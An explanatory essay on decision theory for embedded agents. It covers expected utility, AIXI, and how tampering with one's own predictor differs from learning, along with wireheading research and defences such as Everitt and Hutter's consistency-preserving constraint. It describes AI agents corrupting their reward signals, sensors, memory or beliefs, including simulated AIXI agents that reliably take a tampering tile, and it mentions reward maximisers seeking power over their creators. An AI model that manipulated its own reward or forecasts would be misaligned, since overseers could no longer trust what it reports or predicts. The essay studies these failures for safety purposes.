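# Utility functions for agents that can alter their own predictions

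## How standard models divide an agent into prediction, utility and choice

Most of economics, philosophy and artificial intelligence share an account of how a rational agent chooses. The agent, which may be a person, a company or a computer program, forecasts what each available action would lead to, scores the possible results, and takes the action whose results score best on average. People who use this account normally assume that the agent's actions can change its forecasts only by teaching it something about the world. This assumption fails if the agent can alter the machinery that makes its forecasts.

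Any agent that engineers build has such machinery. A robot's forecasts come from a program stored in memory, which is a physical object in the same world as the robot's arms. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, observe that work on rational agents typically assumes a well-delineated entity with one channel for actions and another for observations. They call this unrealistic for robots, which are part of the world they interact with. A dualistic agent stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through the two channels, while an embedded agent's own machinery is part of the environment. Most standard theory concerns dualistic agents.

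The predictor is the part of an agent that assigns probabilities to the possible results of each available action. The utility function assigns a number to each possible result, with higher numbers for results the agent prefers.

### The expected-utility rule

A robot has to get to the far side of a river, either by crossing a bridge or by taking a longer detour. Its predictor assigns a probability of 0.7 to the bridge being safe. Its utility function assigns 10 to crossing the bridge if it is safe, -20 to crossing it if it isn't, and 4 to the detour in either case.

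| | Bridge safe (0.7) | Bridge unsafe (0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 10 | -20 | 1 |
| Detour | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The expected utility of crossing is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (-20) = 1, which is less than 4, so the robot takes the detour. It would be indifferent at a probability of 0.8 and would cross at anything higher. In general, for an action *a* with possible results *x*:

EU(a) = Σₓ P(x | a) · u(x)

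P is the predictor's contribution, u is the utility function, and the choice rule is to pick the action with the largest total.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) gives a compact model of an agent that acts many times. At each time step the agent sends out an action and receives an input (other writers say "observation" or "percept"). The history is the whole sequence of actions and inputs so far. The agent's beliefs are weights on programs that might be producing the inputs. In Hibbard's example, a program produces input 1 with probability 0.8 and input 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. That program gives the sequence 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that acts like a fair coin gives the same sequence a probability of 0.125, so three inputs barely distinguish the two, though a long run in which about four out of five inputs are 1 would.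 The agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, multiplying each program's weight by the probability that program gave to the inputs received, then rescaling the weights so that they add up to 1.

The utility function now scores histories, and a discount function shrinks the scores of later ones. If each step multiplies the weight by 0.9, a result ten steps away counts for about 35 percent of an immediate one. The weights of an endless future then add up to a finite total, which lets the agent compare endless futures at all. Writing *h* for a history, *ha* for that history followed by action *a*, *hao* for the same with input *o* added, |h| for the length of the history, *t* for the present step and *w* for the discount, Hibbard's rule is:

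v(h) = w(|h| − t) · u(h) + maxₐ v(ha)

v(ha) = Σₒ P(o | ha) · v(hao)

The value of a history is its discounted utility plus the value of the best next action. The value of an action is the average value of the histories it may lead to, weighted by their forecast probabilities.

In the second line, the action appears to the right of the bar in P(o | ha), as part of the history the predictor conditions on. P and u are the same functions at every step, and the notation has no symbol for an action that replaces P with a different function. This formalizes the separation assumption that one can specify the forecasts independently of what the agent wants and does, and that acting changes them only by supplying evidence.

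AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, takes the same rule to its limit. Its predictor is a Bayesian mixture over every computable environment. Simpler environments start with more weight, and in Hibbard's version each extra bit in a program's length halves that weight. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total future reward, where reward is a number included in each input. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) presents AIXI as the limiting case of Bayesian agents with ever richer classes of models. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) stresses that AIXI is complete because it specifies the starting weights, which Bayesian statistics alone leaves open. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes, neither AIXI nor the measure of intelligence that goes with it is computable, so nobody can run AIXI, and it is not among the environments it considers.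 It is useful as a simple model in which predictor, utility and choice are clearly separate.

### What the separation buys

The classical support for separating belief from value comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which derived probabilities and utilities together from a person's preferences. Earlier work had derived them separately. According to *On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021), Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti took the value of money for granted and derived a person's probabilities from the bets that person would accept, while John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took probabilities for granted and derived utilities from preferences.

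He starts with states, outcomes and acts. States are features of the world that the agent is uncertain about and cannot control. Outcomes are what the agent cares about. An act assigns an outcome to every state, so in the robot's table the columns are states, the rows are acts, and the cells hold the values of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that the point of the scheme is to attach desire to outcomes and belief to states.

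Savage then infers beliefs from preferences between bets. If someone can win the same prize by betting on rain tomorrow or on a coin landing heads, and she prefers to bet on rain, she considers rain more probable. This inference works only if her values don't affect the comparison, which two of Savage's axioms ensure. One requires her to rank outcomes in the same order whichever state is actual. The other requires that changing the size of the prize never change which event she prefers to bet on. Given these and his remaining axioms, Savage proved that exactly one probability function, together with a utility function whose zero and unit can be chosen arbitrarily, represents her preferences as maximising expected utility.

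Separating prediction from utility lets people work on one half of an agent at a time. In Hibbard's agent, for example, a designer can replace the predictor or the utility function without changing the other. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, use this freedom to extend AIXI from rewards to a wide class of utility functions on histories. They do this partly because an agent that maximises reward would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it. Wyeth and Hutter would like a modular utility function that the user can specify.

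Separating prediction from utility also helps with learning. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) restates the classic theorem that if a Bayesian mixture gives some weight to the true environment, its forecasts converge on the true probabilities under any policy (any rule for choosing actions). The designer can therefore trust the predictor to improve without first deciding what the agent is for. However, the guarantee covers only the inputs that follow from the actions the agent actually takes, so a robot that always takes the detour may stay wrong about the bridge forever. The robot's goals affect which evidence it collects, but not how a given piece of evidence changes its beliefs.

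Predictions and utility functions are open to different kinds of criticism. An engineer who thinks a probability of 0.7 is too low can point to the bridge's maintenance records, but those records have no bearing on whether -20 is the right utility for a fall. Everitt and colleagues connect this with David Hume's view that reason serves the passions and with Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis that essentially any level of intelligence can go with any goal. If that is right, improving the predictor will not fix a bad utility function.

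These benefits come with a drawback that Savage's critics identified long ago. Under one of his axioms, the sure-thing principle, the agent ignores any state in which the acts being compared have the same outcome. This is sound only if the choice of act doesn't change the probabilities of the states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a smoker deciding whether to quit. Length of life seems like a natural choice of state, but smoking shortens life, so the acts change the probabilities. Savage's theory requires a different description, in which the states are ways the smoker's body might be disposed to react to smoking. Such a description may always exist, but whoever chooses the states must already know which ones the agent regards as independent of its acts, and that is part of what the agent believes, which the method was supposed to measure. The philosopher Richard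 Jeffrey's rival theory removes the requirement by making every probability conditional on the act, but it gives up Savage's clean division between objects of belief and objects of desire.

Prediction and utility are not fully separate in AIXI either, for a more technical reason. Some programs in its mixture stop producing output, so the probabilities of the next input can add up to less than 1, and the designer has to decide what the missing probability means. Wyeth and Hutter examine one interpretation, in which it is the chance that the history ends, a sort of death. In one of their examples, one action pays 1 per step and another pays 2 but has an even chance of ending the history before the payment arrives. With discount weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3. If the designer instead treats the missing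 probability as a defect of the predictor and rescales the rest to add up to 1, the risky policy is worth 2 and ranks above the safe one, although the payments are the same. Under the death interpretation, the designer must also assign utilities to histories that end early, so the interpretation of the predictor determines what the utility function has to cover.

### Notation, parts and immunity

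People who say that prediction and utility are separate may be making any of three claims, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

The weakest claim is only about notation. The agent's choices can be written as maximising a sum in which P and u are distinct factors. Savage's theorem strictly supports only this claim, since it shows that an agent whose preferences obey the axioms behaves as if it had a probability function and a utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* says that the derived functions need not match the agent's actual beliefs and desires, but that they are probably the best explanation of the preferences. Whether behaviour alone can settle the matter is also disputed.

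A stronger claim is that P and u correspond to different components of a machine, which an engineer could point to and replace. Some machines are designed this way. For example, *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* replaces AIXI's uncomputable mixture of models with one that needs less computation, and treats this predictor as a separate component. Agents that run on large language models are usually built differently. As Meulemans and colleagues describe it, developers first train a network to predict text and then train it further by reward, with the predictive model serving as little more than a starting point for the policy. It isn't clear that any part of the finished network should be called a predictor rather than a chooser. Whether the claim is true therefore has to be checked for each system.

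The third claim, immunity, is that the agent has no motive, or no means, to alter its own forecasts. The opening question challenges this claim, and neither of the others implies it. A formula with P and u as separate factors doesn't specify what the agent can do to the hardware that computes P. Building the predictor as a separate part doesn't help much either, because a predictor with its own address in memory is, if anything, easier to tamper with than one that training has spread across a whole network. Heinisch argues in *Universal agents and utility functions* that once someone runs an approximation of AIXI, the hardware is part of the environment, and a powerful agent can no longer safely ignore what its actions may do to its own code and data. This addresses the means but leaves the motive open, since an agent able to corrupt its forecasts might still have excellent reasons to leave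 them alone.

The robot's table has rows for crossing and for taking the detour, and all three claims hold for both. A real robot would have more options, such as inspecting the bridge or editing its own predictor.

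## What counts as tampering with a predictor, and how it differs from learning

Predictor tampering is an action that changes an agent's later forecasts other than by supplying evidence. If the robot inspects the bridge and finds it sound, its forecast that the bridge is safe rises from 0.7 to 1 because it has learned something. If it instead writes a 1 over the 0.7 in its memory, it ends up with the same forecast without learning anything. Since the new forecast is the same in both cases, one has to know how an action changes the forecast to classify it as learning or tampering.

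### Routes to a different forecast

A robot makes a forecast in several steps. The world affects its sensors, the sensors add to a stored history, an updating rule turns that history into a learned model, and the robot reads probabilities off the model. The robot's actions can interfere with any of these steps.

| What the action changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The choice of observations | The robot reads one contractor's reports and ignores the rest |
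| The inputs | It tapes a photograph of a sound bridge over its camera |
| The stored history | It deletes a record of cracks |
| The learned model | It writes 1 where the model holds 0.7 |
| The updating rule | It installs a routine that treats every input as good news |
| The world | It bolts steel plates to the bridge |

Rewriting the history, the model or the updating rule is tampering under any definition. Bolting steel plates onto the bridge is not tampering, even though it makes the bridge easier to predict, because it actually makes the bridge safer. Choosing what to observe is an ordinary part of learning. A robot that reads only one contractor's reports may stay ignorant, but the reports won't mislead it if its predictor allows for the contractor's bias.

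The photograph is harder to classify. If the robot's history includes the act of taping, a sound predictor will correctly forecast that the camera will go on showing a sound bridge, and will draw no conclusion about the bridge itself. The photograph corrupts forecasts about the bridge only if the predictor loses track of the tape. (Ring and Orseau's delusion box, an imagined device that lets an agent rewrite its inputs before it receives them, works by this route.)

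In 2012 Anja Heinisch explained why an agent can tamper through its memory. In theory, an agent applies a utility function to a history, but a working program has to fetch each from a separate memory location. If the program can write to its own memory, it can overwrite either one. Overwriting the utility function changes how the agent scores results, while overwriting the history changes what the agent takes to have happened, and therefore its model of the world. Heinisch adds that there are several more layers between this description and the binary code.

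Heinisch was trying to define wireheading, an older and looser term for an agent directly raising its measured success. On her definition, an agent wireheads itself if it deliberately creates or looks for gaps between its true utility, calculated from reality, and a substitute utility, calculated from its model of reality. This covers falsified histories as well as falsified rewards. She also warns that accurate predictions of future observations are a sign of a good model only if nothing is interfering with the observations. For example, the robot with the photograph over its camera would predict its inputs perfectly even if its model of the world were poor.

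Stuart Armstrong argues in *Defining AI wireheading* that this definition is too general because it covers almost any agent that pursues a flawed proxy. He would reserve "wireheading" for manipulating a narrow measurement channel. In his example, an AI tasked with raising air pressure wireheads if it builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air, but not if it fills the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide, although that outcome is also unwanted. He accepts that some cases are borderline, because the domes could grow until they merged.

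*Clarifying wireheading terminology* distinguishes tampering with the inputs to a reward function, with the function itself, and with the signal it sends to the learning algorithm. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses "wireheading" for interference with how rewards are computed or observed. These definitions are all about reward, so they leave out an agent that corrupts its forecasts without tampering with a reward.

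### The predictor in a causal diagram

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, do include the predictor. They start from AIXI, a dualistic agent, and move its internal parts into the environment a few at a time. Their final diagram has an arrow for each part that an action might alter:

1. the reward signal
2. the reward function
3. the observation signal
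4. the observation function, which maps states of the world to observations
5. the agent's belief about the current state
6. the rule that updates this belief

An agent tampers with its predictor when it alters its belief or the rule that updates that belief. Majha and colleagues argue that an agent has a reason to alter a part only if that part feeds into its reward. If reward depended directly on the state of the world, the agent would gain nothing by corrupting its observations. In practice a machine has to work out reward from what it observes, so a cleaning robot that loses points for seeing dirt can avoid losing them by closing its eyes. Hibbard proposed calculating reward from the agent's model of the world, so that a robot with its eyes closed would still believe the dirt was there and still lose the points. Majha and colleagues reply that the agent may then alter the belief instead,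 since a robot able to edit its own memory could write in the belief that the room is spotless.

They say it is unclear whether exact Bayesian updating would prevent this. It's hard to see how it could, since Bayes' rule doesn't stop some other process from writing over the answer. (Whether the robot would want to is another matter.)

Majha and colleagues tested part of their taxonomy on a JavaScript platform, introduced in *AIXIjs* (2017), where an approximation of AIXI moves around a small grid. The agent loses a little reward for each move and a lot for walking into walls, and it looks for a dispenser that gives reward with some probability. A blue tile lets the agent tamper. In the platform's original demonstration, stepping on the tile replaces every later reward signal with the largest integer that JavaScript can safely handle, roughly 10¹⁶. Majha and colleagues added versions in which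 the tile alters the reward function, the observation signal or the observation function. On grids from 7 × 7 to 20 × 20, agents with limited computing power sometimes missed the opportunity to tamper, but agents that planned far enough ahead consistently took it.

None of the simulations involved the belief or the updating rule, so only the diagram supports the case for predictor tampering. Even for the other four parts, the simulations are closer to demonstrations than to tests, because a program that maximises reward ought to walk to a tile that gives a reward of 10¹⁶.

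Classifying actions by the part of the system they change can also flag harmless actions. Majha and colleagues define a wirehead-vulnerable agent as an embedded agent that behaves differently from a dualistic one. They concede that this may include some desirable behaviour, such as changing the observation function to collect better data. Likewise, a robot that fixes a bug in its updating routine changes its forecasts without supplying evidence. The repair is predictor tampering by definition but no cause for concern, so a useful test has to examine the forecasts themselves.

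### Conservation of expected evidence

An agent that is about to learn something can't already know which way its forecast will move. If it did, it should have moved the forecast already. More precisely, the average of the forecasts one expects to hold after an inquiry, weighted by how probable each one is, equals the present forecast. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave this rule its name in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, and it is also known as the law of total expectation. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up, the rule follows from splitting the cases where H is true into those with E and those without:

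P(H) = P(E) · P(H | E) + P(not E) · P(H | not E)

So if finding E would raise the probability of H, not finding E must lower it. Yudkowsky's example of people breaking this rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a confessor to accused witches. If an accused woman fled, her accusers took this as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they said the devil had detained her. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) puts the intuition another way: merely contemplating what one might observe adds no information, so it should not change one's probabilities.

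The robot can apply the rule to its options at the bridge. A full inspection reveals for certain whether the bridge is safe. A quick look detects half of all unsafe bridges and never flags a safe one.

| Action | Present forecast, given the action | Forecast afterwards | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full inspection | 0.7 | 1 (probability 0.7) or 0 (probability 0.3) | 0.7 |
| Quick look | 0.7 | 0.82 (probability 0.85) or 0 (probability 0.15) | 0.7 |
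| Edit | 0.7 | 1 (certain) | 1 |
| Steel plates | 1 | 1 (certain) | 1 |

The quick look will probably raise the forecast a little, and this balances a small chance of a large fall. The edit fails the test because editing a number in memory does nothing for the bridge, so the robot's present forecast given the edit is still 0.7. The second column is needed because of the steel plates. They also take the forecast to 1 for certain, but the robot already expects the bridge to be safe if it adds them, so there is no mismatch. (All of this assumes that the forecast itself has no effect on the bridge.)

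In a standard model like Hibbard's, no action can fail the test, because the agent's later forecasts are its present ones conditioned on more history, which makes the equality a theorem. An action can fail only if the agent can treat its later forecasts as the output of a physical machine that might not follow P. The robot then compares what its predictor now implies about the bridge with the forecast it expects the machine to produce afterwards.

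Equal averages alone don't distinguish learning from tampering. Suppose the robot sets its forecast at random, to 1 with probability 0.7 and to 0 with probability 0.3. The later forecasts average 0.7, as they do after a full inspection, but they have no connection with the bridge.

### The reflection principle and the drug

A stricter condition deals with the random edit. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle he called Reflection. Where P₀ is a person's present probability function and P₁ is her probability function at some later time, it requires that

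P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r

In other words, if she supposes that she will later give A a probability of r, she should give it that probability now, treating her future self as an expert. Her present probability then equals the average of her expected future ones. Reflection therefore implies the rule about averages, but it is a stronger requirement. If the robot supposes that a full inspection will lead it to forecast 1, it should now consider the bridge certainly safe, so the inspection satisfies Reflection. If it supposes that the random edit will lead it to forecast 1, it should now consider the bridge only 70 percent likely to be safe, so the random edit violates Reflection.

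Reflection has well-known counterexamples as a rule about what people should believe, and *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects many of them. In the most famous, from David Christensen, a drug called LSQ makes people 99 percent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you are certain that you will take LSQ, Reflection requires you to be 99 percent confident now that you can fly, which is absurd. In Maher's everyday version, someone sensibly discounts any opinion she might form while drunk. Van Fraassen (1995) observed that his critics' examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who knew in advance that he would not be thinking properly when he heard the sirens.

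These examples count against Reflection as a universal rule of belief, but they help classify actions. LSQ does to a person roughly what the edit does to the robot, and in both cases the mismatch between present and future forecasts reveals the problem. Briggs makes the connection precise with a principle called Qualified Reflection. Under this principle, a person should obey Reflection if she is certain that she will conditionalize on true evidence, that is, update by Bayes' rule on things that really happened. Briggs derives this from the probability axioms and a few idealising assumptions, for example that the person knows her own present probabilities. It follows that if an action would make an agent violate Reflection, the agent isn't certain that it will still conditionalize on true evidence afterwards.

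Van Fraassen's main argument for Reflection was that anyone who violates it can be made to lose money. A bookmaker who knows about the edit can pay the robot 0.70 today for a ticket that pays 1 if the bridge is safe. Tomorrow the edited robot will consider 1 a fair price and buy the ticket back, losing 0.30 whether or not the bridge is safe. Briggs replies that a loss like this reveals self-doubt, not incoherence. The robot's forecast today is sound, and raising it to 1 to escape the bookmaker would be a mistake. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) supports this by showing that, without some doubtful assumptions of infallibility, people who violate Reflection but conditionalize face no sure loss. People who update in some other way still face one, and so presumably does the edited robot.

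Reflection can also fail when the inputs arrive through the ordinary channels. In a case that Briggs takes from Maher, you are 90 percent sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed, and you know that he can talk you into being completely sure. If he would guess at random when he didn't know, your probability of heads after he announces heads should be 0.95, but you expect it to be 1. Persi doesn't alter your memory, but part of the change in your forecast comes from his eloquence rather than from evidence. A list of physical routes would classify this case as choosing what to observe, which doesn't look like tampering.

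### A constraint on actions

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) built a related condition into an agent's choice rule to address reward tampering. They imagine a chess-playing agent that gets a reward of 1 for winning and -1 for losing. A sufficiently intelligent agent could make its sensor always report 1 instead of playing chess. They propose that the agent treat reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function rather than as the thing to maximise.

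The agent has two sets of beliefs. B is its predictor, so B(s | a) is the probability that action *a* leads to state *s*, and B(r | s) is the probability that the sensor will then report reward *r*. C is its uncertainty about the true utility function. C(u) is the probability that *u* is the true one, and C(r | s) is the probability that the true utility of *s* is *r*. If the sensor works, these should agree. An action is *consistency-preserving* if, for every state it might lead to and every reward,

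B(r | s) = C(r | s)

Jamming the sensor at 1 breaks this condition. The predictor is then sure of a 1, while the agent remains unsure whether the position on the board is really a win. Everitt and Hutter allow their agent to choose only among consistency-preserving actions. They then prove that every such action satisfies

C(u) = Σᵣ B(r | s) · C(u | s, r)

which is conservation of expected evidence applied to beliefs about utility. The proof takes one line. Bayes' rule puts C(r | s) in the denominator of the last term, the condition lets it cancel against B(r | s), and what remains adds up to C(u). They compare it to looking in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change your opinion about whether there is milk, though seeing milk should. Tampering with the sensor is like holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes as you open the door.

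The main result is that the value of any permitted action reduces to

V(a) = Σₛ,ᵤ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

The agent's expected utility no longer depends on the reported reward, so the agent can't gain by manipulating it. In one of their examples, the agent gives probability 2/3 to the true utility function, on which losing is worth -1, and 1/3 to a rival on which losing is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 on both. Without the constraint, the agent's best plan is to lose on purpose and jam the sensor at 1. Only the rival function fits that evidence, so the agent would become certain of the rival and score the loss as 1. With the constraint, losing is worth 2/3 × (-1) + 1/3 × 1 = -1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

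Everitt and Hutter also ran a toy model with 20 states, ten candidate utility functions and rewards from -3 to 3. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state with a sensor stuck at 3. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only actions that left the sensor working.

The result covers an agent that acts once and receives one reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences to future work. Some faulty sensors also satisfy the condition. In the neutral position, a sensor jammed at 0 satisfies it because the sensor would have read 0 anyway. A sensor that reports wins as losses and losses as wins satisfies it if the agent considers the two equally likely, although the agent would learn the opposite of the truth. Everitt and Hutter reply that the agent has no incentive to tamper in these ways, and that tampering normally takes deliberate effort. A more basic limitation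 here is that the agent uses B to detect tampering with the sensor, so the constraint gives no protection if B itself has gone wrong.

### Forgetting, biased memory and prior damage

Comparing forecasts before and after an action can also give the wrong answer about the predictor itself. Forgetting, for instance, usually fails this test. In William Talbott's example, also in Briggs, you are eating spaghetti for dinner and expect that you will later remember only that you have it 10 percent of the time. You are almost certain now about tonight's dinner, but you know that your later probability will be 0.1. A robot that deletes old logs to free up space is in the same position. Deleting logs is arguably tampering, since it changes forecasts without supplying evidence, but it introduces no false information, and every machine with finite memory has to do something like it.

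Biased memory is more dangerous, and the result depends on whether the later predictor accounts for the bias. Suppose the robot inspects the bridge fully, then keeps the record if the bridge is safe and deletes it if not. If its forecast returns to 0.7 after a deletion, the average forecast is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91, and the plan fails. If the later predictor accounts for the deletion policy, a missing record implies that the bridge is unsafe. The forecast then falls to 0, the average is 0.7, and the plan passes even though the robot has destroyed part of its history.

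Frank Arntzenius describes a case in which monks toss a fair coin to decide whether you travel to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories of the journey with memories of mountains. Whichever way you go, you will arrive with memories of mountains and a probability of 1/2 that you came by the mountains. Your probability before the toss is also 1/2, so the plan satisfies Reflection even though your memory may be rewritten. Once you are on the mountain path, your probability is 1 and you know it will fall to 1/2, so Reflection fails even though nobody will alter your memory. The test detects foreseeable bias, but it can miss a loss of information, and Reflection can fail merely because the agent will later be unable to rule out tampering that never took place.

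Real machines only approximate Bayes' rule, so a strict version of the test would reject nearly everything they do. Briggs argues that an agent who is nearly certain to conditionalize should come close to obeying Reflection, which suggests allowing some tolerance. But a robot with a tolerance of 0.01 per action could still raise a probability from 0.7 to 1 in thirty edits.

The worst case for the test is a predictor that somebody has already altered. Suppose an earlier edit set the robot's forecast that the bridge is safe to 1. The robot now expects any inspection to find the bridge safe, so inspecting passes the test. Restoring the original 0.7 fails, because that would lower the forecast without evidence. Bayes' rule won't help, since it never moves a probability away from 1, however many cracks the robot finds. To discover the fault, an engineer needs something that doesn't depend on the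 current predictor, such as a copy of the forecast from before the edit. Everitt and Hutter similarly suggest deriving C from B using a few states in which the designer can guarantee that the sensor is working. Two well-chosen states were enough in their toy model.

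## Whether a predictor that cannot be tampered with is a coherent assumption

Standard models assume that an agent's later forecasts will be its present ones updated on more history. The following argument concludes that no good predictor could accept this assumption about itself.

1. The predictor is a physical process that the agent's actions can reach.
2. A good predictor represents whatever affects the outcomes it forecasts.
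3. The predictor's later forecasts affect those outcomes, because they steer the agent's later actions.

A good predictor must treat its own state as something that actions can change. If it treats that state as fixed, it contradicts its own forecasts, because it would predict that overwriting any other computer's memory changes that computer's output.

Suppose the robot will reach the bridge tomorrow and is considering today whether to replace the 0.7 in its memory with a 1. A model that holds the predictor fixed forecasts that tomorrow's robot will still use 0.7, take the detour and get 4. But the edited robot will cross, and crossing is worth only 1 by today's forecast. The model overrates the edit by 3 because it mispredicts the robot's action.

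The correct calculation also uses 0.7 to work out what crossing is worth, because the robot has to evaluate its options with some forecast and today's is the only one it has. It would be a mistake for the robot to assume that its forecast will still be 0.7 tomorrow. On this argument, an agent may judge the future by its present forecasts, but it may not assume that those forecasts will stay the same.

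### Sealed hardware, small models and single choices

An engineer could try to make the first premise false by sealing the predictor in hardware that the robot's arms can't reach. Skulls protect brains in a similar way, and in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) partly credit "our protective skulls" for the fact that intelligent agents last at all in our universe. But nobody can completely seal a predictor that learns, because evidence has to get in and change its memory, and other things might get in the same way.

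Sealing a predictor also works less well as agents improve. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) argue that an agent with versatile actuators can usually, in principle, damage or reprogram itself, and that a more intelligent agent is more likely to find a way. Their examples are a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code and a Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock. If a seal does hold, a good predictor should represent that fact, along with whatever would break the seal. Orseau and Ring warn that an agent may behave very riskily if it doesn't recognise that something outside it could alter its computer or memory.

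The second premise is too strong, because no physical predictor represents everything that matters. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) models an agent as an automaton running inside its environment, and shows that the size of its finite internal state space limits its capacity. *Embedded Agency* (2019) observes that an embedded agent is smaller than its environment, whereas a dualistic agent has to be larger. A predictor with finite memory can't hold a complete copy of itself and also represent the bridge.

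The predictor doesn't need a complete copy of itself, however. The robot represents the bridge without representing its atoms, and it could represent its own memory just as coarsely. It might know that the memory is on a stick that can melt, without being able to predict any individual bit. This self-model might not foresee how extra memory would change the robot's forecasts, but it could easily include the rule that a robot with a 1 in that location crosses the bridge. The premise therefore holds in a weaker form, which is that a good predictor represents itself in as much detail as the available actions require. If none of those actions affects the predictor much, it may not need to represent itself at all.

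The third premise fails for an agent that chooses once and then stops, such as a program that recommends a single chess move before somebody wipes its memory. Such an agent makes no later forecasts that could guide its actions. A long-lived agent can also avoid later forecasts by listing in advance what to do after every possible series of inputs, then following the list. But the list has to be stored somewhere, and an agent that can overwrite a forecast can presumably overwrite the list. The exception therefore covers few of the agents that people worry about.

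### Inconsistent, false or harmless

Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't show how bad the assumption is. The idea of a predictor that nothing can tamper with might be contradictory, consistent but false of every physical agent, or false in a way that makes little practical difference.

A predictor that cannot be tampered with is a logically consistent assumption, because AIXI has such a predictor and AIXI's definition is consistent. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, whose policy stays the same whatever happens in the environment. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating him. If AIXI ran outside the universe, on a computer of unlimited power, it would be right to think of itself this way.

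The opposite assumption, that an agent can change itself in any way at all, does lead to a contradiction. Everitt and colleagues point out that a policy is a function from histories to actions. If every action includes a choice of the next policy, there must be at least as many actions as policies. But there are always more such functions than actions. They avoid the contradiction by letting the agent adopt only policies that have names, such as computer programs, which leaves some policies out of its reach.

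AIXI's model of itself is false in any universe that contains AIXI, and AIXI can't correct it because no such universe is among its hypotheses. AIXI considers only environments that are lower semicomputable, which means that a program can approximate their probabilities with estimates that never fall and that converge on the true value. AIXI's mixture of all these environments is also lower semicomputable, but AIXI's choices are not. To forecast the next input, AIXI has to divide one such probability by another, and the ratio of two rising estimates can rise or fall. It then has to find the action with the highest expected reward, and if two actions are nearly tied, their estimated ranking may keep changing. Meulemans and colleagues explain that environments containing an AIXI agent therefore fall outside the class, so AIXI's forecasts in them are not guaranteed to converge on the truth.

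More computing power doesn't help. Theorists study this question with oracles, imagined devices that answer questions no program can. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains that if the hypotheses may use an ordinary oracle, that oracle isn't enough to compute the forecasts of their best predictor. A stronger oracle is enough, but if the hypotheses may use it too, it can't compute the forecasts of their new best predictor.

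The assumption that a predictor can't be tampered with is false in ways that matter in practice. According to Orseau and Ring, AIXI can't predict, even in principle, that people will one day give it new sensors or more efficient code. They say the same of a version of AIXI with limited time and memory, and of the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove the change is beneficial.

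Still, Orseau and Ring accept that treating agent and environment as separate has been "quite successful as a working hypothesis", and the robot example shows why. The robot's utilities range from -20 to 10, a span of 30. If an ordinary action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of scrambling the predictor before the robot chooses whether to cross, leaving out that chance misstates the action's expected utility by at most 0.03. This error is a hundredth of the gap between crossing and the detour, so the robot can safely ignore the chance.

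Deliberate edits to the predictor, however, succeed nearly every time. An agent that searches many options for the highest score may also select one precisely because its model predicts the outcome wrongly. Holding the predictor fixed is therefore a reasonable approximation for a system with a few well-understood actions that have little effect on its own hardware. The approximation gets worse as the system gains more options and gets better at searching them.

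### Beliefs that ignore self-modification

A formal theory of self-modification might be expected to drop the assumption, but Everitt and colleagues keep a version of it. In their model every action has two parts. One acts on the world, and the other selects the policy or the utility function that the agent will use at the next step. They then assume *modification independence*, which means that the agent's beliefs and its possible utility functions ignore the second part. If *h* is a history and *ȟ* is the same history with all record of self-modification removed, the belief ρ satisfies

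ρ(next input | h) = ρ(next input | ȟ)

Everitt and colleagues call the assumption "mainly a technical assumption", and consider it reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity, so that its inputs can't depend on its self-modifications. Their main theorem, that agents with realistic value functions make only harmless modifications, depends on it.

Even with a predictor that cannot be tampered with, the model can handle any edit that only affects what the agent does later, provided that one of the named policies has the same effect. An agent in this model can't modify its beliefs, but it can adopt a policy that makes it act as if it had. For example, a robot that adopts the policy of crossing the bridge whatever happens behaves just like a robot with a 1 in its memory. A realistic agent evaluates that policy with today's forecast of 0.7 and finds that it is worth 1, whereas keeping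 its present policy is worth 4.

A modification-independent belief cannot account for edits that affect the agent's inputs. Suppose the robot displays its forecast on a panel that its own camera can see. After the edit the panel shows 1 instead of 0.7, so the next input depends on the modification. The same is true if the new code drains the battery faster, or if an engineer notices the change and switches the robot off. (Everitt and colleagues leave out the possibility that somebody else changes the agent back.) In all these cases the belief gives the same forecast for an edited robot and an unedited one, so it is wrong about the inputs and no amount of evidence can correct it.

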